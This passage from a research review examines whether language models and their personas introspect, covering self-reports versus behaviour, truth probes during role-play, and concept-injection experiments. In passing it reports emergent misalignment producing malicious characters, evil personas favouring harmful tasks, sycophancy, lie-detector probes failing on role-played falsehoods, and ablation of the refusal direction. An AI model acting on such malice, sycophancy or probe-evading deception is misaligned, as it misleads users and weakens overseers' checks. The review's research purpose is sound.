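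The DeepSeek figures, however, count against introspection. If its self-reports lay 0.12 from the target and its behaviour 0.55, the two must have been at least 0.42 apart on average. A character with access to its own tendencies should have departed from the prompt in its answers where it did so in its behaviour, but DeepSeek's answers stayed close to the prompt.

### Agreement with text still in view

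Questions about broad traits may be the wrong ones to ask. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared them with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory in which the intention to do a specific thing is a main predictor of doing it. For example, they asked whether a model intends to turn over cards carefully in a card game, rather than whether it is cautious. They tested 11 models on the card game, sycophancy, honesty (measured by asking twice for the model's confidence in an answer) and implicit bias (whether the model pairs the names of social groups with good or bad words).

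When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, answers about intentions and attitudes predicted behaviour fairly well. The average correlation was +0.40 over the first three tasks, compared with about +0.47 for intentions in people, while Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. But the model's answers were still in its input when it did the task. A model that has just written that it intends to hold its ground may do so because that is consistent with the preceding text, which requires no information about itself.

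Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations, and then again with personas.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | no clear change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

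The link between self-report and sycophancy disappeared when the models could no longer see their questionnaire answers. The self-reports changed little between the two set-ups, with a correlation of +0.59, but the behaviour changed a lot. Its correlation between the set-ups was −0.02 across models and −0.96 for Qwen 235B, whose pattern of sycophancy nearly reversed. The questionnaire seems to have acted as an instruction, so the agreement in the first column is poor evidence of self-knowledge. The link between self-report and behaviour was much more stable for honesty and implicit bias, although models that said they had a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it.

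The researchers used 30 characters with varied occupations, backgrounds and personalities. A persona gives the model the same identity in both conversations, which might have helped. The characters made self-reports more stable between conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations. But the correlation for sycophancy rose only to +0.09, with an interval that includes zero, and the correlation for honesty fell.

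Without a persona, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B gave self-reports that predicted their behaviour across separate conversations. With personas, their correlations were lower by 0.25 and 0.15 respectively, but still above zero. The Assistant hypothesis predicts a drop of this kind, but the two conditions differed in more than the persona. Without personas, the researchers varied the temperature, the random seed and the wording of the system prompt, whereas with personas they fixed the temperature and varied the character. Correlations also tend to be lower when behaviour varies less, and a baker and a lawyer may be about equally sycophantic. The researchers didn't test whether an outsider could predict the same behaviour, so even the remaining correlations may not reflect privileged access.

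### What the network represents as true

A model playing Charles Darwin will say that an invisible ether carries light. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked whether the network also comes to represent such claims as true. They used a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the activations they produce. They trained it on 800 statements of each kind and rescaled its output:

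Truth score = (raw score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

A typical false statement then scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1.

The characters were ten historical figures and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers collected two sets of claims that are false by modern standards. The character would have believed the claims in the first set and rejected those in the second, which covered the same topics. If playing the character changes what the network represents as true, the first set should move towards the true statements and the second should not.

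Given only a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered in character every time it was asked for its name, birthplace and similar details. Its representation of truth changed much less. The prompt lowered the probe's raw scores for both true and false statements, which may partly reflect the conversation format, but it lowered them less for the falsehoods the character believed. This difference appeared for all 15 characters, though the believed falsehoods still scored close to the other falsehoods.

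Some of the effect isn't specific to the character. Any old-fashioned biography seems to make old-fashioned beliefs look slightly less false. When 32 questions and answers about the character's life replaced the system prompt, the difference was 0.88 in raw probe units. It was still 0.67 when the facts came from other characters' lives.

Fine-tuning allowed a wider comparison. One method trained the model on 300 answers in character. Another, Open Character Training, used a written constitution for the character and the character's reflections on itself. The researchers also tested emergent misalignment, the general malice that networks trained to write insecure code have shown, and that training on harmful medical advice can also produce. To see how firmly each model held to a false claim, they put the claim in its mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked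 questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different claims from the first two. The rise of 0.28 is for claims of historical evil, such as denials of atrocities, which showed the largest effect. Neutral claims showed almost no change. The comparison is still informative because a character trained with the same recipe and number of examples as the misaligned model also shifted less than that model did. The order was the same in Qwen 3 8B, but the rises were smaller, at 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15.

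The 14.2% figure is the most informative about introspection. The model trained on in-character answers did not give way on everything, since it defended true period beliefs 64.9% of the time. When it withdrew a false belief, it often stayed in character. The probe's score for a claim also weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (an average correlation of 0.21). So information that a claim is false apparently still affects the character's replies. This does not show that the character can report that information, which the challenge did not require.

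Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a truth probe may track how plausible or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. Their result also concerns facts about the world, while introspection concerns facts about the model. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed to Gemma 3 27B a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. They trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers. The training included cases where the model was told to answer everything with its opposite, so that the probe would not merely track the expected reply. General science questions kept roughly the same representation over the conversation. For questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the probe came to classify answers as false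 that it had earlier classified as factual, and vice versa.

When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the representation switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. A story about a conscious language model changed the representation much less. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence of role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model believes. It is unclear why the historical characters had so little effect by comparison. It may be because of the subject matter, or because of the long conversation in which the model had apparently already taken a position.

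A probe fitted to the Assistant is not a reliable check on a persona's claims about itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on personas that reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the probes failed to flag their false statements. A new probe did separate true statements from false ones during role-play, so the activations still contained that information.

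### Preferences follow the persona

Preferences behave differently from facts about history. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B repeatedly choose between two tasks, and calculated from the choices how much each model favoured each task. They then trained a probe to predict these values from the model's activations. In Gemma, the probe rated harmful tasks 4.52 points below matched harmless ones with the default Assistant, but 1.15 points above them with an evil persona. A similar probe trained on another model's encoding of the same text did not show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation is unlikely to explain it.

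The evil persona seems to use some of the same internal mechanisms as the Assistant. Its preferences correlated negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15), yet the probe trained on the Assistant predicted them with a correlation of +0.24 when applied to the persona's own activations. Steering along the probe's direction also changed how often Gemma chose the steered task, from about 5% to about 95%, under all six personas tested. But steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, and a probe did not transfer between Qwen's Assistant and a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be a sadist.

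A persona that reports liking harmful tasks could therefore be describing a real state in the activations that affects its choices. Gilg and colleagues compared the probe with choices, not with self-descriptions, so we don't know whether such a report would depend on that state or only on the word "evil" in the prompt.

Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) did use self-descriptions in *The Quine Test*, but for a different purpose. They had models describe themselves, put each description in another model's prompt, and checked whether the reader model's choices on 110 paired options moved towards the writer's. Ordinary self-descriptions produced no average gain at any length. But when the writer was following an explicit policy of about 150 words, such as one to favour caution and put humans first, its description moved readers' choices 0.185 closer to its own on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving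 readers the policy itself moved their choices 0.198 closer.

A model in an assigned role can write a self-description good enough to reproduce its preferences. But the model had the policy in its prompt and may just have restated it. Ordinary self-descriptions failed the test, but they may still have been accurate, since a true description can be too vague to act on. The test measures how much behaviour a self-description specifies and provides very little evidence about where the description came from.

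### No access, or the wrong tasks?

The gap between a persona's self-report and its behaviour might mean the persona lacks access to whatever drives the behaviour. Or the self-report may correctly describe a fictional character whose traits the tasks don't bring out.

There is good evidence that the choice of task matters. Personas change a model's choices a great deal when those choices concern what the prompt is about, as with the evil persona and harmful tasks. Yang and colleagues also narrowed the gap between self-report and behaviour by having models name their assigned traits, work out which ones the situation involved and plan accordingly before acting. The average squared difference fell from 1.13 to 0.89, and 12 of 13 models improved. In a comparison on seven models, reminding the model of its persona was enough to achieve most of the benefit, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning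 achieved none. The models evidently had the persona available but did not always apply it.

But the remedy shows the model a description of the character just before it acts, the same condition that made self-report and sycophancy agree in a single conversation. It moves the behaviour closer to the description but doesn't show whether the original description drew on any knowledge of the behaviour. Most of the gap also remained, on tasks chosen because they reveal these traits in people.

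The two explanations are compatible. A model can describe a cautious character correctly and still fail to predict that it will gamble when playing that character. On present evidence, the most plausible account of trait questionnaires under persona prompts is that the answers come mainly from the prompt, while the behaviour depends on the prompt and many other factors. This is consistent with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models without personas tend to state a policy when asked about their habits.

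To separate the explanations, researchers need to ask the persona to forecast its behaviour as well as describe itself. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) offers a suitable design, in which a model playing a character forecasts its own moves in a game about trusting another player with money. The informative cases are those where the model's behaviour departs from its prompt. Suppose a model with a cautious persona turns over 20 of the 32 cards, and an outsider who has read the same prompt guesses 8. If the persona also forecasts 8, its forecast comes from the prompt. If it describes itself as cautious but forecasts 20, and is reliably right across many such cases, it has information about the model's behaviour that the prompt did not supply.

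## What does a model notice when a concept is injected into its activations?

When a model describes or predicts its own behaviour, it may have taken the answer from the prompt. Concept injection avoids this problem because the experimenter changes the model's activations but not the prompt, so nothing in the prompt shows whether a trial has an injection. Lindsey ran the test on Claude models, which answered as their default Assistant, and most later studies use his wording or something close.

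### One trial, step by step

Suppose the concept is dust. The experimenter gives the model the request "Tell me about dust" and records the activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. The experimenter then does the same for many other words and averages the results. The concept vector is the difference:

v(dust) = (activation for "Tell me about dust") − (average activation for the same request about other words)

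The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common and leaves mostly what is specific to dust.

In a new conversation, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half the trials. Just before the words "Trial 1", the experimenter starts adding the vector to the residual stream, and continues through the question and every token of the reply:

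new activation = old activation + strength × v(dust)

Claude Opus 4.1 was asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so ..." When a concept was injected at strength 2, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, the model replied that it noticed something unusual, a sense of dust that felt artificially prominent. Without an injection, it replied that it detected nothing.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scores the reply. To pass, the reply must be coherent, claim a detection, name the right concept, and claim the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own mention of the concept. Other details don't count toward passing. The feeling of artificial prominence may be an embellishment suggested by the talk of injected thoughts.

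In these experiments, the detection rate is how often the model reports an injection when there was one, the identification rate is how often it also names the concept, and the false positive rate is how often it reports an injection when there was none.

### What Claude could do

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the trials. The released Claude models had no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. The pass rate is low but would be hard to reach by luck, since the model has to pick the concept from its whole vocabulary.

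How well the model detected an injected concept depended heavily on the layer and strength Lindsey used. Opus 4.1 did best at strengths of 2 and 4, with a sharp peak at one layer. It usually didn't report weak injections, and strong ones took over the reply. With "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust as though it could see one, and with "vegetables" it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it, as if it had forgotten it was a language model. When the concept was injected at later layers, the model sometimes began to deny noticing anything, then broke off when it started writing about the concept, such as amphitheaters.

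A model might claim to detect an injection just so that it can talk about the injected concept, such as dust. To test this, Lindsey used a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still reported 18% of injections. Leaving out the explanation of the experiment had a larger effect. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies hinted at the concept.

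None of these trials gave Claude another persona. The nearest comparison is with "helpful-only" versions of the same models, which share a base model with the released versions but were post-trained to avoid refusals. Lindsey used them to separate a model's capabilities from its character's demeanour. Some helpful-only versions often reported thoughts when none had been injected, while some older models did better as helpful-only versions because the released versions were reluctant to take part. How a character has learned to talk about itself therefore affects both its detection rate and its false-positive rate.

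### Does "yes" mean that the model detected something?

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Opus 4.1 passed Lindsey's check for this, but a much smaller model did not. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected a thought injected at a particular sentence. They compared the logits, or raw next-token scores, for "yes" and "no". After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", a strong injection at the first layer gave an apparent accuracy of 97.3%. But the same injection raised the logit for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on this question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

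When "yes" was not one of the possible answers, the same model showed partial access to an injection's strength and location, even though its answers to the yes-or-no question were worthless as evidence. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, and then swapped the strengths to cancel any preference for one position. The model chose correctly up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance, and did better when the strengths were further apart. It also picked out which of ten sentences contained an injection with up to 88% accuracy. It could do both only when the injection was in the early layers. Hahami and colleagues think the network gradually dampens the disturbance but needs many further layers to turn it into an answer.

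*Introspection or entropy?*, a sceptical analysis of 14 open models, suggests that Lindsey's check may miss a general shift, because the answer to "Is the Earth flat?" starts so far from "yes" that even a large change in the logits may not flip it. On average, injections moved the models no further towards "yes" on the detection question than on factual ones, although individual models differed widely in both directions. Injections also tended to weaken strong preferences for either answer, so several models became less sure that the Earth is round. However, these results are averaged over seven layers and five injection strengths, which could hide a real effect, since Lindsey found success only in a narrow range.

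The evidence of detection is better in larger models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, studied Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even when these models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" at their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without one, and later layers suppressed the difference. Injections lowered those odds on factual questions whose answer is no. Some of the detections were still spurious. At one setting, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it agreed with either of these claims, but only the excess is evidence of detection.

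Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested the yes-bias explanation in Gemma 3 27B. If some concept vectors trigger detection only because they point partly towards "yes", the opposite vector should push the model away from "yes". They injected the difference between two concept vectors in both directions. When both concepts were easy to detect, both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain. Gemma also kept reporting injections, with no false positives, under a prompt that penalised it for mentioning any concept.

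A general shift towards answering "yes" therefore explains the result in Llama 8B, and may explain it in other small models. Hahami, Sinha and Jain acknowledge in a later paper, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), that the problem may not arise in models as large as Claude Opus 4.

### An injection, or just something unusual?

In Lindsey's design, every injection also puts the network in an unusual state. Singh and colleagues separated the injection from the unusual state with prompt-only trials, in which the prompt describes the model as obsessed with a concept but nothing is injected into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false positives, but they also frequently labelled the prompt-only trials as injections.

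Singh and colleagues added a third answer, for manipulation through the text, because a model with only two options could not say that the prompt was responsible. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen strongly preferred "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced the original result but failed this version too. The failure is surprising because the model could read the sentence about the obsession in the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They do not conclude that these models lack introspection, since a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them.

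Defenders reply that sensing an irregularity can itself be introspection. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue this using Lindsey's criteria. They showed three models ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and took the first output token as the answer. The models located the injection in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% by guessing. They scored below chance when the injected vectors were random but the same size, so a large disturbance was not enough. The 44% to 66% averages are somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues had kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials.

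Locating an injection may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of OLMo 3 32B to identify which of nine sentences had been altered. Even when the network's weights were random, the classifier was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. After a little pre-training, it reached 98.3% while the model's own answers were still at chance. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, so this kind of report doesn't require a trained Assistant. But if the architecture itself spreads information about the injection so widely, a model's ability to report the location is weak evidence that it can inspect the rest of its computation.

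The two sides agree on much of what happens but disagree about what to call it. A model can respond to a disturbance inside its network that can't be detected from its input, which gives it privileged access in a narrow sense. No one has shown that it also represents the disturbance as a change to its own thoughts.

### Does the model know what the concept is?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is wrong but not what. On this view, when the model names the right concept, this is because the injection is still pushing it to talk about that concept. They injected 821 concepts and found that detection was much more common than identification. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections and named up to 13.9%, while Llama detected up to 31.7% and named up to 12.9%. Neither model had any false positives.

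The wrong guesses suggest that the models did not have even partial access to the content of the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. With partial access, the models should have guessed related words, such as "water" or "ship" for "ocean".

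Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change identification without changing detection. In one experiment, they replaced the model's "Ok" before the first trial with the injected word, such as "Bread". This raised Qwen's identification rate by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection when the reply began. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less. This drop was significant for injections at later layers but not at earlier ones, where the researchers had more reason to trust the detections.

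The timing of the guesses also fits their account. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, and correct ones after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer. The model seems to produce a default word unless continued steering pushes it towards the right one. Lindsey's results with random vectors also fit this account. At high strength, Opus 4.1 reported 9 of the 100 vectors and named words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania" with no discernible pattern.

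A model can often name an injected concept once the claim to have detected one has been written for it. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) began the reply with such a claim and checked the next word. The injected concept came first in 49 of 101 cases for one model and 93 of 99 for another. The paper notes that this does not show spontaneous detection.

The best evidence against a purely content-agnostic account comes from a model that can also process images. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B a blank grey image, injected a concept, and asked what it saw, whether it detected a thought and what the thought was. In 31.3% of trials, Gemma gave the exact word as its thought without claiming to see the object. When they injected the concept but asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind,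 Gemma named the concept in 3.3% of trials. If steering alone produced the correct names, the two figures should have been similar. The different wording may explain part of the gap, since Lederman and Mahowald found that small changes to such a request moved Qwen's probability of saying "apple" from 97% to about 2%. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that asking about injected thoughts gives Gemma some access to their content.

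None of the five other models showed this advantage, although one could not follow the comparison prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61.3% of injections but gave the exact word in only 3.3% of trials, fewer than when it was simply asked for a word. Lederman and Mahowald would predict this pattern.

Gemma's ability to detect injected concepts was also fragile. When the image showed an unrelated object, detection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and correct identification almost disappeared. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues doubled the injection strength, Gemma claimed to see the injected object in 51% of trials. Under a reworded prompt, it reported injected thoughts for 93% of object pictures even though nothing had been injected, naming associations such as "temptation" for an apple. A false positive rate near zero therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and has to be measured again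 for each new prompt.

### What a persona could keep or lose

A persona could affect a model's ability to detect that something is unusual separately from its ability to identify what it is. The gap between these two abilities is already large in some models and small in others.

| Model and study | Detected | Detected and named | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
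| Gemma 3 27B, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 61.3% | 4.7% | 0 of 151 |

The studies scored replies differently, and the last two rows accept near matches to the injected word.

A model speaking as a persona may deny an injection even when the signal is still present in its activations. Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations, and detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The unaltered model had evidently been denying many injections that it could have reported. A persona may be just as reluctant to report injections, so an experimenter should also look at the odds of "yes" in the middle layers. The best layer and strength for injection may also differ between characters, so a test at a single setting could make a character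 seem to have lost the ability when it would still detect injections at another setting.

Measuring how well a model identifies injected concepts requires a separate baseline for each character, because characters probably have different default guesses. If a pirate character says "rum" whenever he is asked to name a thought, he will be right every time the experimenter injects that concept. His correct answers count as identification only to the extent that he names the injected concept more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked just to say a word under the same injection.

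## Can a speaker other than the Assistant detect an injected concept?

Macar and colleagues came closest to testing this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They injected concepts into Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62, keeping the layer and strength the same while changing the conversation format. They used Gemma's normal chat template, which has markers separating the user's turns from the Assistant's, and five other formats. With the chat template, Gemma reported 38.2% of injections on average across 500 concepts and had no false positives.

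| Format | What the model reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The standard user and Assistant turns | Highest detection, no false positives |
| Raw user-assistant | The same dialogue as plain text, without the template | Lower detection, no false positives |
| User detects | A dialogue with the roles reversed, so that the user has to detect the injection | Lower detection, no false positives |
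| No roles | Plain text without any role labels | Lower detection, no false positives |
| Alice-Bob | A third-person narrative in which Alice, a researcher, tests Bob, an AI | Confabulation |
| Story framing | A request to write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state | Confabulation |

Macar and colleagues contrast confabulation with the 0% false positive rate of the other formats, so by "confabulation" they presumably mean that the model reported an injected thought when none had been injected.

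Gemma can therefore distinguish an injection from no injection outside the Assistant's turn, even when the speaker has no label. This is evidence against the strict hypothesis that only the Assistant can detect injections. The Assistant role may still improve detection, which was highest in the standard format. But the researchers chose a layer and strength that worked well in that format and computed the concept vectors from prompts written in it, so some of the drop in other formats may come from a poorly matched injection. Tuning the injection separately for each format would show how much.

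Both formats that produced confabulation are fiction. In a story about a researcher who plants thoughts in an AI, readers expect the AI to notice one, and a network trained to predict text may write that scene regardless of what is in its activations. The story format also makes it unclear what counts as a correct answer, because Gemma is writing about an invented AI. Within the story, that AI can truthfully report a planted thought even if nobody has injected anything into Gemma.

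None of the formats gives the model a detailed character, although the online summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls them "persona variants". Bob, for example, is still an AI in a laboratory, with no occupation or personality of his own. Most of the formats change the speaker's position in the conversation and leave the character vague, whereas a prompt to speak as a pirate would change the character but keep the Assistant's turn.

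### What changes in post-training

The Assistant might have an advantage because the ability appears only after post-training. Macar and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma the same dialogue with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, and injected vectors computed from the base model itself. At all but the highest strength, it claimed to detect a thought in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with an injection. It made the same claim in 42.3% of trials without one. Subtracting the false positive rate from the detection rate gives:

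Base model: between 39.5 − 42.3 = −2.8 and 41.7 − 42.3 = −0.6 percentage points

Post-trained model: 38.2 − 0 = 38.2 percentage points

The base and post-trained models answer yes about equally often when a concept is injected. Without an injection, the post-trained model answers no, while the base model answers yes as often as it does with one. The base model has no settled Assistant persona, so its "Assistant:" may be just another character in a document about thought injection, much like Bob.

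OLMo 3.1 32B helps show when in training the change occurs, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good replies, the detection rate was 11.5 points below the false positive rate. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), it was 9.8 points above.

DPO uses pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, the training minimises

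loss = −log σ(β × [log r(preferred) − log r(rejected)])

where r is a reply's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen copy, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected reply to push away from.

To see whether this contrast mattered, Macar and colleagues trained the supervised OLMo model further on 5,000 pairs, changing one thing at a time.

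| Further training | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 points |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two replies | +14.3 points |
| DPO with preferred and rejected replies randomly swapped | +0.6 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies | −13.5 points |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 points |

The topic of the pairs mattered much less. Multilingual pairs alone added 14.9 points and mathematics pairs alone added 7.8, so the model apparently did not need examples about injected thoughts.

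After supervised fine-tuning, a model already answers as an assistant but cannot tell whether a concept has been injected. This is some evidence against the Assistant hypothesis, because having an Assistant character is evidently not enough for detection. Preference training may instead teach a general way of answering questions, which could carry over to other characters or could be tied to the Assistant's turn, where the training took place.

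DPO is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. When Macar and colleagues applied it to the base version of Gemma, the best difference was 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's released model. OLMo's scores are also low in absolute terms. After DPO, the official model both detected and named the concept in only 3.5% of trials.

### How Gemma gets from "no" to "yes"

Macar and colleagues also traced the computation inside Gemma using features, which are patterns of activity that an interpretability tool separates out from part of a layer. Just after the injection, a very large number of features, which they call evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some are specific to a subject, such as one for geological terms that responds when the concept is granite, and others respond to things like interjections. Each contributes little, but together they suppress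 a much smaller set of "gate" features in later layers.

The gates push the answer towards "no". The most important one is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls when the researchers add a concept vector or its opposite. When Macar and colleagues injected concepts but returned up to 200 gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into trials without an injection, Gemma reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The features that push most directly towards "yes" had no comparable effect. On this evidence, Gemma reports an injected thought largely because the injection suppresses the gates that normally make it answer "no".

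The main gate is also active in ordinary web text, just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "a resounding NO", so it is not specific to the Assistant or to talk about AI. The model might therefore use the same gate when it plays a pirate who denies having strange thoughts. It might not use the gate when it plays a character who believes in omens, and would then report injections constantly, as the base model does. Measuring the gates while the model plays each character would test this.

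In the base model, the gates respond much less to an injection. This comparison is slightly unfair because the tool that identified the features was trained on the post-trained network, but a cruder test without that tool gave a similar result. Replacing the output of one component at layer 45 with its average value lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2% in the post-trained model, while no component had a meaningful effect in the base model.

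### A new ability or a more disciplined reporter?

Post-training might build the ability to detect an injection. Alternatively, the network might already register the disturbance, and post-training might only teach the model to say yes when it is present and no when it is absent. Macar and colleagues favour the first explanation for the gates, which they think post-training develops rather than merely brings out. A workshop abstract of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* is worded more loosely and describes introspection as "largely elicited by post-training".

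Some evidence from base models favours the second reading. The base version of OLMo 3 32B could usually pick out the altered sentence in Rubin and colleagues' test, whereas the base version of its close relative, OLMo 3.1 32B, fails the yes-or-no test. Picking a sentence is easier, since there is always one to find, but a model that can do it must have some usable information about the disturbance. It seems to lack a connection between that information and a claim to have noticed a thought.

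Training a model to refuse harmful requests also seems to have taught it to deny having internal states. Removing Gemma's refusal direction, which distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, made it report far more injections. False positives rose too, but the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate still grew from 10.8 to 56.5 points. This test used a lower injection strength than the others. The share of trials in which Gemma also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. A simpler version of the procedure helped in four other models, though the best gain in OLMo was only 14.6 points. Removing a random direction did not help.

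Macar and colleagues then tried to undo the denials with preference training, using about 1,000 pairs at a time on five finished models. This was the closest they came to varying a character's temperament. When the preferred replies affirmed internal states or their functional equivalents, detection generally rose while false positives stayed near zero. When the preferred replies only expressed emotions such as surprise and delight, false positives also rose sharply. Training on tentative replies made no difference. An excitable persona could therefore look introspective because it says yes too often, while one that assumes it has thoughts might report more of the real injections.

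A model can get better at reporting injections while getting worse at another kind of self-knowledge. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that, when added to Gemma's activations, raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 points without any false positives. The same vector made Gemma worse at noticing that someone else had written one of its replies, lowering its success rate from 36.3% to 16.1%. The vector had made Gemma more assertive, which contributed to both changes.

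*The Introspection Gap*, a post on a researcher's blog, also attributes large differences between related models mainly to behaviour. A 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model had a net detection score of −48.8%, or +20.0% excluding the 44% of replies that were refusals. One change to the prompt raised the score to +39%. Two other fine-tuned versions of the same base model, 32B-Coder and 32B-Insecure, scored +58.5% and +55.0%. If 32B-Insecure was trained to write insecure code, as its name suggests, then a kind of training that often produces a malicious character left detection almost intact. However, the experiments were not designed to compare characters, and the post found that a prompt that helps one model can ruin another's performance.

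The two readings can both be partly right. The network probably carries some signal of the disturbance before post-training, and post-training probably makes the answer depend on that signal. A persona could then keep the signal but lose this dependence. Like the base model, it would make many reports unrelated to the injections.

### A signal behind the denial

A model's answer can also change dramatically without retraining. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking whether the model detected anything, so the answer had to draw on the results that a transformer stores for earlier tokens. They began the reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

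With a plain description of the experiment, an injection raised that probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. Anyone reading the replies would have concluded that the model could not do the task. The researchers then added a document that explained how a transformer's earlier states can influence its later ones and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" was now 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of trial, was therefore

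½ × (39.9% + 99.2%) ≈ 70%

where 50% is chance.

Even without the document, injections pushed the answer strongly towards "yes" in the later layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found this using the logit lens, a method that reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. The effect was largest around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and then dropped sharply just before the output.

The researchers tested six choices of background document, including none, with four descriptions of the experiment. A true explanation was not essential. Accuracy was 84% when they gave the model the same informative document but falsely told it that they had fine-tuned its weights. It was also 84% when they replaced the document with meaningless filler text and asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". With the plain description, a poetic document raised the probability of "yes" to 47% without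 any injection, and an injection then lowered that probability instead of raising it. The informative document does not help every model. It reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

A persona prompt is also text placed before the question, and could have effects of this size for reasons unrelated to who is speaking. If a pirate detected 40% of injections and the Assistant almost none, the pirate's prompt might only have allowed the model to report a signal that was present under both prompts. An experimenter would need to try other prompts of similar length and compare the model's middle layers, as well as its answers, across prompts.

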